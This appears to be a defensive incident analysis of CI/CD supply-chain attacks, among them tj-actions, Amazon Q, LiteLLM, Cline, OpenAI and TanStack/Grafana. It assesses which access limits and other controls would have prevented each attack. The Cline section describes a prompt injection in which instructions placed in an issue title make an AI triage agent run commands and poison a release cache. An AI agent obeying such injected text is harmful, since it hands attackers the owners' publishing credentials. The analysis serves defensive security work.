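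Most of the leaked secrets soon became useless. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the majority were temporary repository tokens, which expire when the workflow run ends. The rest included a few dozen credentials for services such as npm, Amazon's cloud and the container-image site Docker Hub, along with another kind of GitHub access token. In a separate analysis, GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found 603 secrets, of which 466 (77%) were temporary repository tokens. The other 137 included cloud keys and personal access tokens.

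When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm that only 1%, or about six, were still valid. Many owners had replaced their secrets by then, so the rest may have been dangerous when they leaked. Owners had also deleted the logs of 256 runs before GitGuardian could read them, so its total is probably too low.

Because the attackers printed secrets in the logs, temporary tokens also looked safer than they are: by the time someone found and decoded a log, the job had usually finished and its token had expired. But code running in the job can use the token immediately, and at Coinbase the attackers had written their code specifically to collect it. Read-only permissions would have prevented anyone from using a token stolen this way to change agentkit's code, even before the token expired.

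### Verdicts along the chain

The attackers depended on excess access at every step before they reached Coinbase. In the table, "prevented" means the chain would have ended at that pipeline.

| Pipeline | What its task needed | What the attackers took | With narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpotBugs, sonar-findbugs | Probably access to that repository only | A token that could add members to SpotBugs' main repository | Prevented |
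| SpotBugs, main repository | No access to reviewdog | A token that could move reviewdog's tags | Prevented |
| tj-actions, code check | Read the code and perhaps comment on it | A token that could rewrite changed-files | Prevented |
| Coinbase, agentkit | Probably read access | A temporary token that could write to agentkit | No reported damage to prevent |
| Other users of changed-files | Read access at most | Temporary tokens and some lasting credentials | Limited |

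The conclusion about sonar-findbugs is the least certain of the first three, because nobody has publicly explained why that workflow needed a personal token. Still, a workflow in a side repository is unlikely to have needed the power to add members to the main one. Attackers could still have damaged sonar-findbugs with a token limited to that repository, but they could not have used it to reach reviewdog.

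SpotBugs' main repository is the clearest case, since a pipeline that builds a Java tool doesn't need permission to change another project's code-review actions. It had that permission through the token of a maintainer who worked on both projects. SpotBugs could also have kept the token in an environment open only to its main branch, so that the workflow on the throwaway branch would not have received it. However, the attackers' first token could add members, so they might have been able to remove that restriction.

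At tj-actions, the third-party code checker ran with a personal access token, according to Wiz. A repository token with read access to the code and write access to pull requests would have let it check the code and comment. SC Media reported that the maintainer later revoked the stolen token and said no tj-actions project would use personal access tokens again.

Reviewdog automatically invited contributors to join its GitHub organisation and gave them write access. Ending this practice would have been sensible, but it would not have affected this attack, because the attackers used an established maintainer's token. According to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*, reviewdog's first explanation was that the attackers had either abused these invitations or taken over a contributor's account.

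The changed-files tool only lists changed files, so it never needs a publishing token or a cloud key. If an ordinary user's job contained one that none of its steps used, the user could have removed it without affecting the job. But developers often use the list to decide which packages to rebuild, and the same job may then publish them. That job needs the publishing token, so the user would have to list the files in one job and publish from another. The list is only a few lines of text, so it is easy to pass between jobs.

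The verdict for these users is "limited" because even a well-confined job would have leaked its temporary token. In a public repository, a read-only token gives access to little that a visitor couldn't already see. Some projects may have escaped serious harm this way. GitGuardian found 15 runs in which the malicious code executed but had no secrets to print. This finding supports CloudSkiff's account from 2021 because an outside company examined these logs.

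### What pinning to a commit hash would have stopped

A workflow that pinned changed-files to the full hash of a clean commit was safe on 14 March, even if its jobs had access to many secrets, because moving the tags did not change which commit it ran. But most users had not pinned the action this way. GitGuardian looked at about 85,000 edits to workflow files that mentioned the action over six months, and only 30% used a hash.

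Pinning could also have protected tj-actions itself, but only if eslint-changed-files had pinned the reviewdog action to a hash. If tj-actions had only pinned eslint-changed-files in its own workflow, that fixed version would still have fetched whatever reviewdog's "v1" tag pointed to. Stiliadis (2025), in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, warned that users who searched only their own code for the compromised action could miss nested uses like this one. The lockfiles that GitHub introduced in 2026 record nested actions as well as direct ones.

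Codecov's account suggests that its GitHub action downloaded the Bash Uploader while it ran. If so, pinning the action with a hash or lockfile would not have protected users, because the pinned action would still have fetched the altered script from Codecov's website. To catch the change, users had to check the hash of the script itself. An action that downloads a program, installs the latest version of a package or pulls a container image by tag leaves the same gap.

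A hash also doesn't identify who wrote a commit. GitHub lets people view and use a commit made in someone's copy of a project through the original project's address. The attackers used this feature to prepare malicious commits for reviewdog before they moved its tag. Someone could also propose replacing a pinned hash with one that appears to belong to a trusted project but comes from a stranger's copy. GitHub shows a warning on such a commit's page, but a reviewer who sees only two 40-character hashes might not open that page.

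Users also have to update their pins when an action's maintainers fix a bug. Anyone who updated to the newest version of changed-files during those 21 hours would have pinned the malicious commit. Many projects leave updates to a bot, and some merge the bot's pull requests without human review. The malicious commit got into changed-files this way, after the attackers added it to a genuine pull request from the update bot Renovate and the repository merged it automatically. Users who waited a few days before each update would have avoided the malicious version, because GitHub removed it within a day.

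Pinning would not have prevented either theft at SpotBugs. In the first, the pipeline ran a file from a stranger's pull request, and in the second it ran a workflow that the attackers had written. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Workflows Attack Affects Hundreds of Repos, Thousands of Secrets* reports that the GhostAction attackers of September 2025 also planted their own workflows. A project that pins every action can still lose its secrets to someone who can add a workflow, unless that workflow cannot access them.

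## AI developers' pipelines: Amazon Q, LiteLLM, Cline and OpenAI

Many users of tj-actions/changed-files lost secrets because they ran a third-party tool alongside credentials it didn't need. Several AI developers had set up their pipelines in much the same way. Between July 2025 and October 2026, malicious code ran in the pipelines of Amazon, LiteLLM and OpenAI, and someone published an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline. None of the four reported a loss of model weights. The incidents involved software that people use to access models, such as coding assistants and desktop apps. Much of it runs on developers' computers, often alongside cloud passwords and keys for paid access to models.

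### Amazon Q: a build token that could change the code

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant, available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon kept the extension's code in a public GitHub repository and built it with CodeBuild, a pipeline service from its cloud division, AWS. CodeBuild could automatically build proposed changes, including those from strangers.

The build configuration held a GitHub token. CodeBuild needs such a token to fetch the code and to create webhooks, the messages GitHub sends when something changes. This token could also commit code to the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls it "inappropriately scoped".

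An attacker opened a pull request containing code that took the token from the build environment's memory when CodeBuild ran it. The attacker then used the token to commit malicious code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0 of the extension. AWS found that the malicious code reached customers but never ran, because it contained a syntax error. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one, 1.85.0. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) added that the attacker had used the same method to take the token for another repository, its software kit for .NET developers.

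Narrower access would have prevented the malicious release. To test a stranger's change, the build only had to read a public repository and perhaps report a result. With a read-only token, the attacker could have read only what was already public. CodeBuild needs permission to create webhooks when someone first sets up automatic builds, but that doesn't require permission to change code. The release didn't harm customers, but only because the attacker made a mistake.

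Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had worked with AWS on the same weakness, and AWS responded by making a build's memory harder to read. AWS also warned that code in a build can access anything the build environment can. It therefore advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically in CodeBuild's ordinary environment, and to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary".

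### LiteLLM in March 2026: a scanner beside the publishing tokens

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers call many companies' models through one interface. Its pipeline, which ran on CircleCI, tested the code, checked it with the security scanner Trivy, and published packages to PyPI and container images to two registries.

LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explained in *Security Townhall Updates* after the attack that all these steps shared one environment. It held long-lived credentials for all three stores, and any step, including the scan, could read them.

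The LiteLLM attack began at Trivy, where a criminal group called TeamPCP took a privileged token from the build pipeline in late February, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* (2026). *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that the group got in through a workflow that used the risky pull_request_target trigger. Trivy's maintainers disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the group used the remaining credentials to move the version tags of trivy-action and release a malicious version of the scanner itself.

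LiteLLM's pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised copy ran during a scan and gave the attackers the publishing credentials. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI without going through the pipeline, and they uploaded 1.82.8 soon after. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an outside server. In an analysis for Boost Security, Proulx (2026) found that the malware in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

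The official notices give different figures for how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its download count fits the longer period. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions of LiteLLM together would be installed only 68,000 times in 40 minutes. In 152 minutes they would be installed about 258,000 times, and the malicious versions' share would be 46%. This is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations fetch the newest version.

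Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of the packages it contained.

Narrower access would have prevented the two releases. A scanner has to read the code, but it doesn't need permission to publish. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a job without the publishing credentials, the compromised copy could not have taken them. CircleCI already offered a way to do this, and CloudSkiff had used it in 2021 to keep its secrets away from Codecov's script. Dholakia and Jaff agree that the compromised package "had access to secrets it should not have had".

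The attackers also used a compromised account to deface 15 of the organisation's GitHub repositories and make 70 private ones public, according to Proulx. If that account's credentials came from the same pipeline, isolating the scanner would have prevented this too, but it isn't clear where the attackers got them.

LiteLLM divided its pipeline into isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, and released a clean version from the new pipeline on 30 March. It also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts short-lived identities from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. PyPI doesn't accept them from CircleCI, so LiteLLM set up trusted publishing on GitHub Actions.

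### LiteLLM in October 2026: a valid release ordered by an intruder

Seven months later, the rebuilt pipeline itself published malware. The weak point was another automated system, an experimental platform where AI agents wrote code and opened pull requests in LiteLLM's repositories.

The platform held a GitHub token for opening pull requests. The token belonged to the account that owned LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, written by LiteLLM staff (Jensen and Wang, 2026), describes how an employee accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository on 27 May. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

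On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and copy the owner's token. The attacker then ran workflows on new branches to collect the secrets available to LiteLLM's pipelines, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker also tried to make the release repository fetch the package from a malicious source. This needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

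A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used two stolen tokens, one to start a release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI froze it at 13:23. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

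A narrower token for the agent platform would have prevented the attack as it happened, because a token that could only propose changes could not have lifted the restriction on the release repository. Narrowing the release pipeline's own permissions would not have affected the attack, because the pipeline was used for its intended job of building, signing and publishing that package.

A narrower token might not have removed the danger, though. An account that can push a branch can often run a workflow on it, as the attackers did at SpotBugs, so the attacker might still have collected the two engineers' tokens that way. Under that week's rule, those tokens were enough to order a release, although the attacker would still have needed a way to get malicious code into it. The physical device would have been a stronger barrier if the owner's token could not have removed it, as Jensen and Wang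 acknowledge.

### Cline: test credentials that could publish to everyone

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent with extensions for code editors and a command-line version. One of its workflows, added on 21 December 2025, used Anthropic's model Claude to read and respond to each new issue (a bug report or question from a user). Another workflow published a test release every night.

The issue workflow's repository token allowed it to read the code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, its agent could run commands on the runner, and anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The nightly workflow held publishing tokens for npm and two editor extension stores.

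Those tokens could also publish production releases. Security researcher Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and that Cline used the same publisher for its test and production extensions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published the test and production versions of its command-line tool as the same package.

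The workflows also shared a build cache. A stranger could get the agent to run commands by putting instructions in an issue's title, then use the cache to pass malicious files to the nightly release. Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply and published the finding on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the weakness and says the company removed the workflows within 30 minutes of publication.

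Cline then replaced its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. npm's page for the organisation showed no active tokens, so the mistake wasn't visible there. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, with an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline deprecated it, according to Likhith (2026) of StepSecurity. Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

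It isn't certain how that person got the token. Khan had tested the first step only on a copy of the repository, where it worked every time. Cline's real nightly workflow failed in unusual ways between 31 January and 3 February, and Khan thinks someone had tampered with its cache, most likely through the issue workflow.

If that is right, narrower access would have prevented the theft. An agent can sort bug reports without running arbitrary commands or writing files that a release will later use. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and not using caches in any workflow that holds publishing tokens.

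Separating the test credentials would only have limited the harm. The services did not offer tokens limited to test releases, so Cline would have needed a separate package name and publisher for them. A thief could then have sent malware to people who had chosen the nightly version, but not to ordinary users. Cline told Khan that its production workflow required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a publishing token can upload without going through that workflow.

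Incomplete revocation contributed to the attacks on Trivy and Cline and to LiteLLM's October attack. In each case the owners knew that credentials were exposed and replaced or removed something, but left one credential working. These cases are a strong practical argument for short-lived credentials, which expire even if the person cleaning up overlooks them. Cline has since moved its npm releases to short-lived identities, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026).

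### OpenAI: a signing certificate in a job that ran outside code

OpenAI uses a GitHub Actions workflow to sign its Mac programs: the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser, and two versions of its coding agent Codex. Apple notarizes software by checking a submitted program and issuing an approval. By default, macOS blocks newly downloaded programs without that approval.

The workflow had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and notarization material. Someone who stole both could have distributed malware that looked like ChatGPT and passed Apple's checks.

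On 31 March 2026, the workflow downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios, one of the malicious releases that attackers had published from a maintainer's account. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not take the certificate. It cites when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". This probably means that the malware had finished before the job received the certificate. OpenAI did not publish the job's timings, so outsiders can't check this. OpenAI also reviewed every notarization made with the old material and found no unexpected ones.

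OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, rebuilt all four products and worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Mac users had until 8 May to update, after which older versions would get no support and might stop working. OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate because macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It judged the delay acceptable because a fake app would lack notarization and macOS would warn users about it, although they could still override the warning.

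OpenAI says the root cause was a misconfigured workflow, which referred to an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. Both faults made it easier for the malicious version to get in, but neither explains why the certificate was in a workflow that downloaded and ran outside packages.

A separate signing job would have kept the malicious Axios package away from OpenAI's signing certificate, just as a separate publishing job keeps dependencies away from a publishing token. The signing job would have needed Apple's signing tools but not Axios, so the package would never have run on a machine that held the certificate. OpenAI would then have had no reason to replace the certificate.

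On that basis, the verdict is "prevented". The harm here is the forced replacement, as OpenAI found no sign of theft. Isolation would not have stopped the malware from altering the app before signing. OpenAI checked its published software and found no such change, but a more patient attacker might have made one instead of looking for keys.

### What a minimum release age can stop

A minimum release age makes a package installer ignore versions published too recently. With a three-day minimum, the installer skips a version published yesterday and installs an older one that still meets the project's requirements. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and recommends setting it once for a whole computer, so that it covers every installation. Unlike pinning, it still lets the project receive updates automatically, but later.

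The setting works well against recent attacks because people usually discovered the malicious versions within hours.

| Malicious release | Time before removal, quarantine or warning |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours |

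A one-day minimum would have kept the first four out of any pipeline that enforced it. It might not have kept out Cline's unauthorised version 2.3.0, because the maintainers deprecated that release instead of removing it and published the corrected 2.4.0 about eight hours after it. Once 2.3.0 was a day old, an installer that ignored the deprecation warning could have chosen it for about eight hours, until 2.4.0 was also old enough to install. A waiting period is therefore most reliable when the index removes bad releases.

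If everyone waited before installing new releases, malware would probably be discovered somewhat later, but it would still be discovered. Some discoveries do depend on users. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. But security researchers also regularly scan PyPI for malware, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged Cline 2.3.0 about 14 minutes after its publication.

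Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises projects to combine the setting with a scanner that finds known flaws. No practical delay would have helped against SolarWinds' backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. The setting covers only what the package installer handles, so a workflow that downloads a scanner or a script directly from a website, as Codecov's users did, needs another check.

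### Signing certificates in OpenAI's source repositories

OpenAI was still introducing minimum release ages when it had its next incident in May 2026. Attackers poisoned TanStack packages through the project's own release pipeline, and the malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the new settings would have prevented the download, but those computers had not yet received them.

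The malware used the employees' access to enter a limited number of internal source repositories and took what OpenAI describes as limited credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, including its iOS, macOS and Windows apps. OpenAI found no misuse, but again replaced the certificates and re-signed its apps. Mac users had to update by 12 June, five weeks after the previous deadline. The exposed certificates apparently included the macOS certificate that OpenAI had introduced after the Axios incident, since it needed replacing too.

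The attackers acted through employees' devices, not a compromised build pipeline, so narrower pipeline permissions would not have affected the outcome. Even if OpenAI had isolated every signing job perfectly, it would still have had to replace certificates that were readable from a laptop.

A source repository is a poor place for a signing key because far more people need to read the code than to sign releases. Every developer who downloads the repository may also get a copy of the key. Deleting the file later doesn't remove it from earlier commits, just as Codecov's deleted storage key remained in an earlier layer of the container image. Encrypting the file helps only if those developers can't get the password.

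It is safer to keep the key in a signing service, in hardware designed never to release it. The signing job sends the service a hash of the finished app and gets back a signature. An attacker who takes over the job can obtain signatures during the takeover, but can't steal the key and use it to sign malware later. The service can also record every request, so the company can check its signatures against its releases. If the company finds an unexpected signature, it may still have to revoke the certificate, which would also affect genuine apps.

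Some projects can sign releases without storing a long-lived key. In November 2026, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, according to its incident reports. The pipeline proves its identity with a short-lived token, receives a certificate for a temporary key, signs the release and discards the key. This suits container images, whose users can check which workflow signed them, but Mac apps still need a certificate that Apple recognises. Keyless signing also would not have stopped LiteLLM's October attack, because the company's own pipeline signed the malicious release and the intruder did not need to steal the key.

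## TanStack and Grafana: attacks on pipelines with short-lived credentials

In many of the earlier attacks, intruders copied a password or token that a pipeline had stored. The JavaScript project TanStack stored no publishing token in its pipeline, and its release workflow used short-lived credentials to upload packages to npm, as GitHub recommends. On 11 May 2026, an attacker still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes.

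The malicious versions stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The victims included two OpenAI employees and Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software. An extortionist later used one of Grafana's stolen credentials to copy all of its source code.

### How a stranger's pull request reached the release workflow

TanStack keeps its Router libraries in one GitHub repository. A workflow there built the code in each pull request to measure how it would affect the size of the finished packages, then posted the result as a comment. The workflow used the risky pull_request_target trigger, which let it comment on pull requests from outsiders.

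The workflow's author had tried to make this safe by using two separate jobs. One built the stranger's code with read-only permissions, and the other ran only TanStack's own code and posted the comment (Linsley, 2026, *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise*). This stopped the stranger's code from writing to the repository but didn't protect the build cache, because a job saves files there with a separate internal credential that the permissions in the workflow file don't restrict. The trigger also runs jobs in the context of the main project, so the files went into the same cache that the release workflow used.

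The attacker opened a pull request at 10:49 UTC. GitHub held back TanStack's ordinary tests because a maintainer must first approve them for a new contributor. That rule does not cover pull_request_target, so the size measurement started immediately. By 11:29, the job had saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry under the name the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposed code with an exact copy of TanStack's own, so that the pull request showed no changes, then closed it and deleted the branch.

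The poisoned entry stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned files and ran them during the build.

The release job had permission to request an identity token, which it needed for trusted publishing. The malicious code took a token from the runner's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the tests that came before it. The maintainer had merged another fix a minute after the first, so the same thing happened in a second run, and each package received a second malicious version.

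Accounts differ on how the attacker published the packages. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reports that the attacker used a GitHub login token stolen from the release job, and the attacker posted such a token in a commit message at 19:50. However, the US government's vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), and the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), both attribute the uploads to the workflow's own short-lived identity. The advisory also lists the identifier of the trusted publisher involved. The maintainers' account is more convincing, since a GitHub login token does not by itself grant the right to publish on npm.

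On the day of the attack, Linsley left open whether the size measurement used GitHub's cache component. SafeDep helps answer that question by reproducing the setup file that the measurement shared with the release workflow. The file includes the cache component.

### How far the malware spread

An outside researcher posted a detailed analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. Linsley attributes the quick discovery partly to luck, because the broken tests made the attack easy to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer.

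TanStack could not delete the malicious versions because npm does not let a maintainer remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack instead marked the versions as deprecated and asked npm's security team to remove them. Linsley says this added hours during which people could still install the malware.

The malware also searched for other packages that its victims maintained, then republished them with the same malicious code. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy breach. By the next day, security companies had counted at least 169 affected packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral, though the companies' totals differed and were still changing.

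### Why npm accepted the uploads

TanStack had configured npm to accept packages from the Router repository's release workflow on the main branch. The malware's identity token met those conditions because it came from that workflow on that branch. The token did not identify the step or program that requested it, or show that the tests had failed. GitHub recorded each run as a failure a few seconds after the uploads.

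Stricter conditions would have made no difference. Even if TanStack had required a particular environment or a reviewed workflow file, a token from its real release job would have met those conditions too.

The malicious packages also had valid provenance attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, according to HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The attestations named the real repository, commit and build process. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) likewise reports that the releases were signed and appeared legitimate to npm.

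Whether those releases deserved Level 3 is debatable, because that level requires a build service to keep separate builds from influencing one another, and a stranger's build had passed files to a release build through the cache. The signature was valid, but customers could not tell from it that this requirement had not been met.

Comparing two independent builds, as SolarWinds now does, would have been more useful. Each malicious package contained a 2.3-megabyte file that was not in TanStack's source code. A second build on a clean machine without the cache would not have included that file.

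### Verdicts on TanStack

Narrower publishing rights on npm would not have affected the attack, because the attacker published the Router packages, which the release workflow was meant to publish. TanStack might ideally have limited each run to publishing the packages its merge had changed, but its trusted publisher was tied to a repository and workflow, not to the contents of a release.

TanStack's existing limits probably reduced the harm. The attacker published malicious versions of 42 of its 295 npm packages, or 14%. The Query, Table, Form and Virtual packages, which TanStack develops in other repositories, were clean. Seven maintainers had publishing rights across TanStack's packages, so a token stolen from one of them might have exposed many more packages.

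The job that measured package sizes had excess access because it could write to the release workflow's cache, which it didn't need to do. Removing that access would have prevented the attack, as it would have at Ultralytics. But TanStack couldn't remove it by changing the job's permissions, because GitHub's permission settings did not cover the cache. TanStack would have had to stop using pull_request_target to build strangers' code. Under the ordinary pull_request trigger, a stranger's job cannot write to the main project's cache.

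A separate publishing job that restored no cache and ran no outside code would also have prevented the attack as it happened. The malware would have run in the build job, without permission to request an identity token. The tests would have failed there, so the publishing job would never have started. A more careful attacker could still have altered the packages before the build job handed them over. To prevent that, TanStack would also have had to build its releases without the shared cache, which would have made the builds slower.

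Whether human approval would have helped depends on when the maintainer had to give it. GitHub can require a reviewer to approve a job before it starts, but that would not have stopped the attack. At 19:15, the reviewer would have seen a harmless fix that a colleague had just merged, and would have had good reason to approve it. The malware would then have run inside the approved job.

Requiring a maintainer to approve the packages after upload would probably have prevented the attack. If npm had held them in its staging area, the maintainer would have found 42 new versions from a failed run, followed six minutes later by 42 more. Few people would have approved them without asking questions. npm made staging generally available on 22 May, eleven days after the attack.

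### What TanStack changed

According to SafeDep, TanStack stopped using pull_request_target for the size measurement that evening and turned off caching in its shared setup the next morning. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack replaced the trigger with workflow_run, which starts one workflow after another has finished. The two accounts are compatible, because a project can build a stranger's code in an unprivileged pull_request workflow and then use workflow_run to start a privileged one that posts the result. This is safe only if the privileged workflow never runs anything the stranger supplied.

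TanStack also pinned its actions to commit hashes and planned to let only core maintainers change workflow files. It considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, but its maintainers disagreed about it, because many open-source contributors start by sending a small fix. Masiero adds that TanStack did not think the restriction would have stopped the attack, which is puzzling because the attack began with a stranger's pull request.

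### Grafana's missed credential

Malware from a TanStack package ran on Grafana's runners at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first malicious upload. No researcher could have issued a warning in that time. A one-day minimum release age would probably have protected Grafana.

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) sets out what happened next.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
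|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malware runs on Grafana's runners and steals credentials, which Grafana then replaces |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An intruder makes a malicious commit through an account called grafana-delivery-bot |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The intruder begins copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The extortionist publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
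| 16 May, 19:33 | Grafana has suspended or replaced all credentials it knows to be affected |
| 17 May, 23:23 | Grafana finishes replacing or suspending other credentials the intruder might have reached |

Grafana believed on 11 May that it had replaced every stolen credential, but it had missed one. Grafana's timeline suggests that the people who stole the credential passed it to a separate extortionist. The copying had been going on for 43 hours when Grafana's security team learned of the extortionist's demand.

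Most of Grafana's code is open source, but the private repositories contained internal tools, some features of its cloud service, and business contacts' names and email addresses. The extortionist threatened to publish the code unless Grafana paid. Grafana refused, citing the FBI's published guidance.

Grafana says the intruder downloaded its code but did not alter it, although the timeline also includes malicious commits that Grafana's staff had to find and reverse. Mandiant, a security firm Grafana hired to check its findings, reported more narrowly that it found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in "production repositories delivered to end users". Grafana found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

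The clean-up still took a lot of work. Grafana froze non-critical code changes for more than a week, scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and did 2,300 pull request reviews in one critical repository.

### Why replacing stolen credentials often fails

Grafana's mistake resembles the incomplete clean-ups at Trivy, Cline and LiteLLM. After a theft, a company has to replace every stolen credential, because the thief needs only one that still works. If there are 100 to replace and the company has a 1% chance of overlooking each one, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

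Attackers can also make revocation dangerous. NewMaxx describes a component of the May malware that wipes a computer when the owner revokes a stolen token. The commit message in which the attacker posted the GitHub token contained the same threat. A company should therefore disconnect an infected computer and preserve its data before revoking the token, although the token stays usable until then.

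In June 2026, GitHub introduced a tool for companies on its enterprise plan that revokes all of one user's credentials at once. It should help after an employee's laptop is infected, but a company that suspects one user can still overlook a bot.

### What Grafana's remedies would have changed

Grafana now uses a token broker, a service that holds a powerful credential outside the pipeline and gives each job a weaker, temporary one. A job might prove its identity to the broker with a short-lived token, as it would to a package registry. The broker checks what that workflow is allowed to do and returns a credential that can, for example, read two repositories for an hour. Grafana required each repository to pass a full review and use the broker before lifting the freeze on it.

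Temporary credentials would have prevented the theft of the source code the way it happened. The intruder first used the bot account 60 hours after the malware ran. A one-hour credential would have expired 59 hours before that, even though Grafana forgot to replace the stolen one. This would have worked only if the bot's permanent key had stayed in the broker. Otherwise, malware on the runner could have taken the key and used it to create new temporary credentials.

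A faster attacker could have started copying repositories within the hour, so limits on what each credential can read also matter. The missed credential let the intruder copy all of Grafana's repositories, though few pipeline jobs need to read them all. If the credential had covered only the repositories its job used, the intruder could have copied only those. The broker would then be an attractive target, because anyone who controlled it could issue credentials for every repository it served.

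Grafana also audited 280 GitHub applications, which are non-human accounts that can access many repositories. It reduced their permissions and removed several. An audit before May would have limited the harm if it had led Grafana to narrow the bot's access. Removing applications also leaves fewer credentials to replace in an emergency.

On 27 May, Grafana stopped its repositories from uploading container images directly to the public site Docker Hub, and they now upload to a registry on Google's cloud instead. This would not have affected the theft of source code, and Grafana determined that its Docker Hub credentials were safe. The change guards against a worse outcome, in which an intruder who can commit code uses a repository's pipeline to send users a malicious image. It works if a separate process, with its own credential, checks the images before publishing them.

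In an earlier attack, someone had exploited one of Grafana's workflows through pull_request_target. Grafana Labs' *How to detect vulnerable GitHub Actions at scale with Zizmor* describes how the company responded by adopting Zizmor, a program that searches workflow files for such mistakes. After its own attack, TanStack planned to require Zizmor too. It would have been more useful to TanStack than to Grafana, because TanStack's fault was in its workflow file, whereas Grafana's pipeline ran the malware through a package the company had good reason to trust.

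### The dispute over trusted publishing

GitHub ranks removing long-lived credentials from pipelines above every other defence against these attacks, and recommends trusted publishing as a way to do so. After the TanStack attack, some developers said trusted publishing has risks as well as benefits. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises their objection that an attacker who takes over a workflow can still obtain credentials for every package tied to its repository.

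Linsley also complained that once a project has set up a trusted publisher, nobody has to review each release, and any code in the workflow can obtain permission to publish. Linsley suggested either returning to npm's older short-lived tokens with manual review or adding a check to detect uploads from an unexpected step.

The disagreement is partly about what trusted publishing replaces. GitHub compares it with a token stored in the pipeline, and trusted publishing is better than that, even in TanStack's case. The malware could have taken a stored token from the release job just as easily, and the attacker could have kept using it after TanStack cleared the cache. A project that already published automatically with a stored token also loses no human check when it switches.

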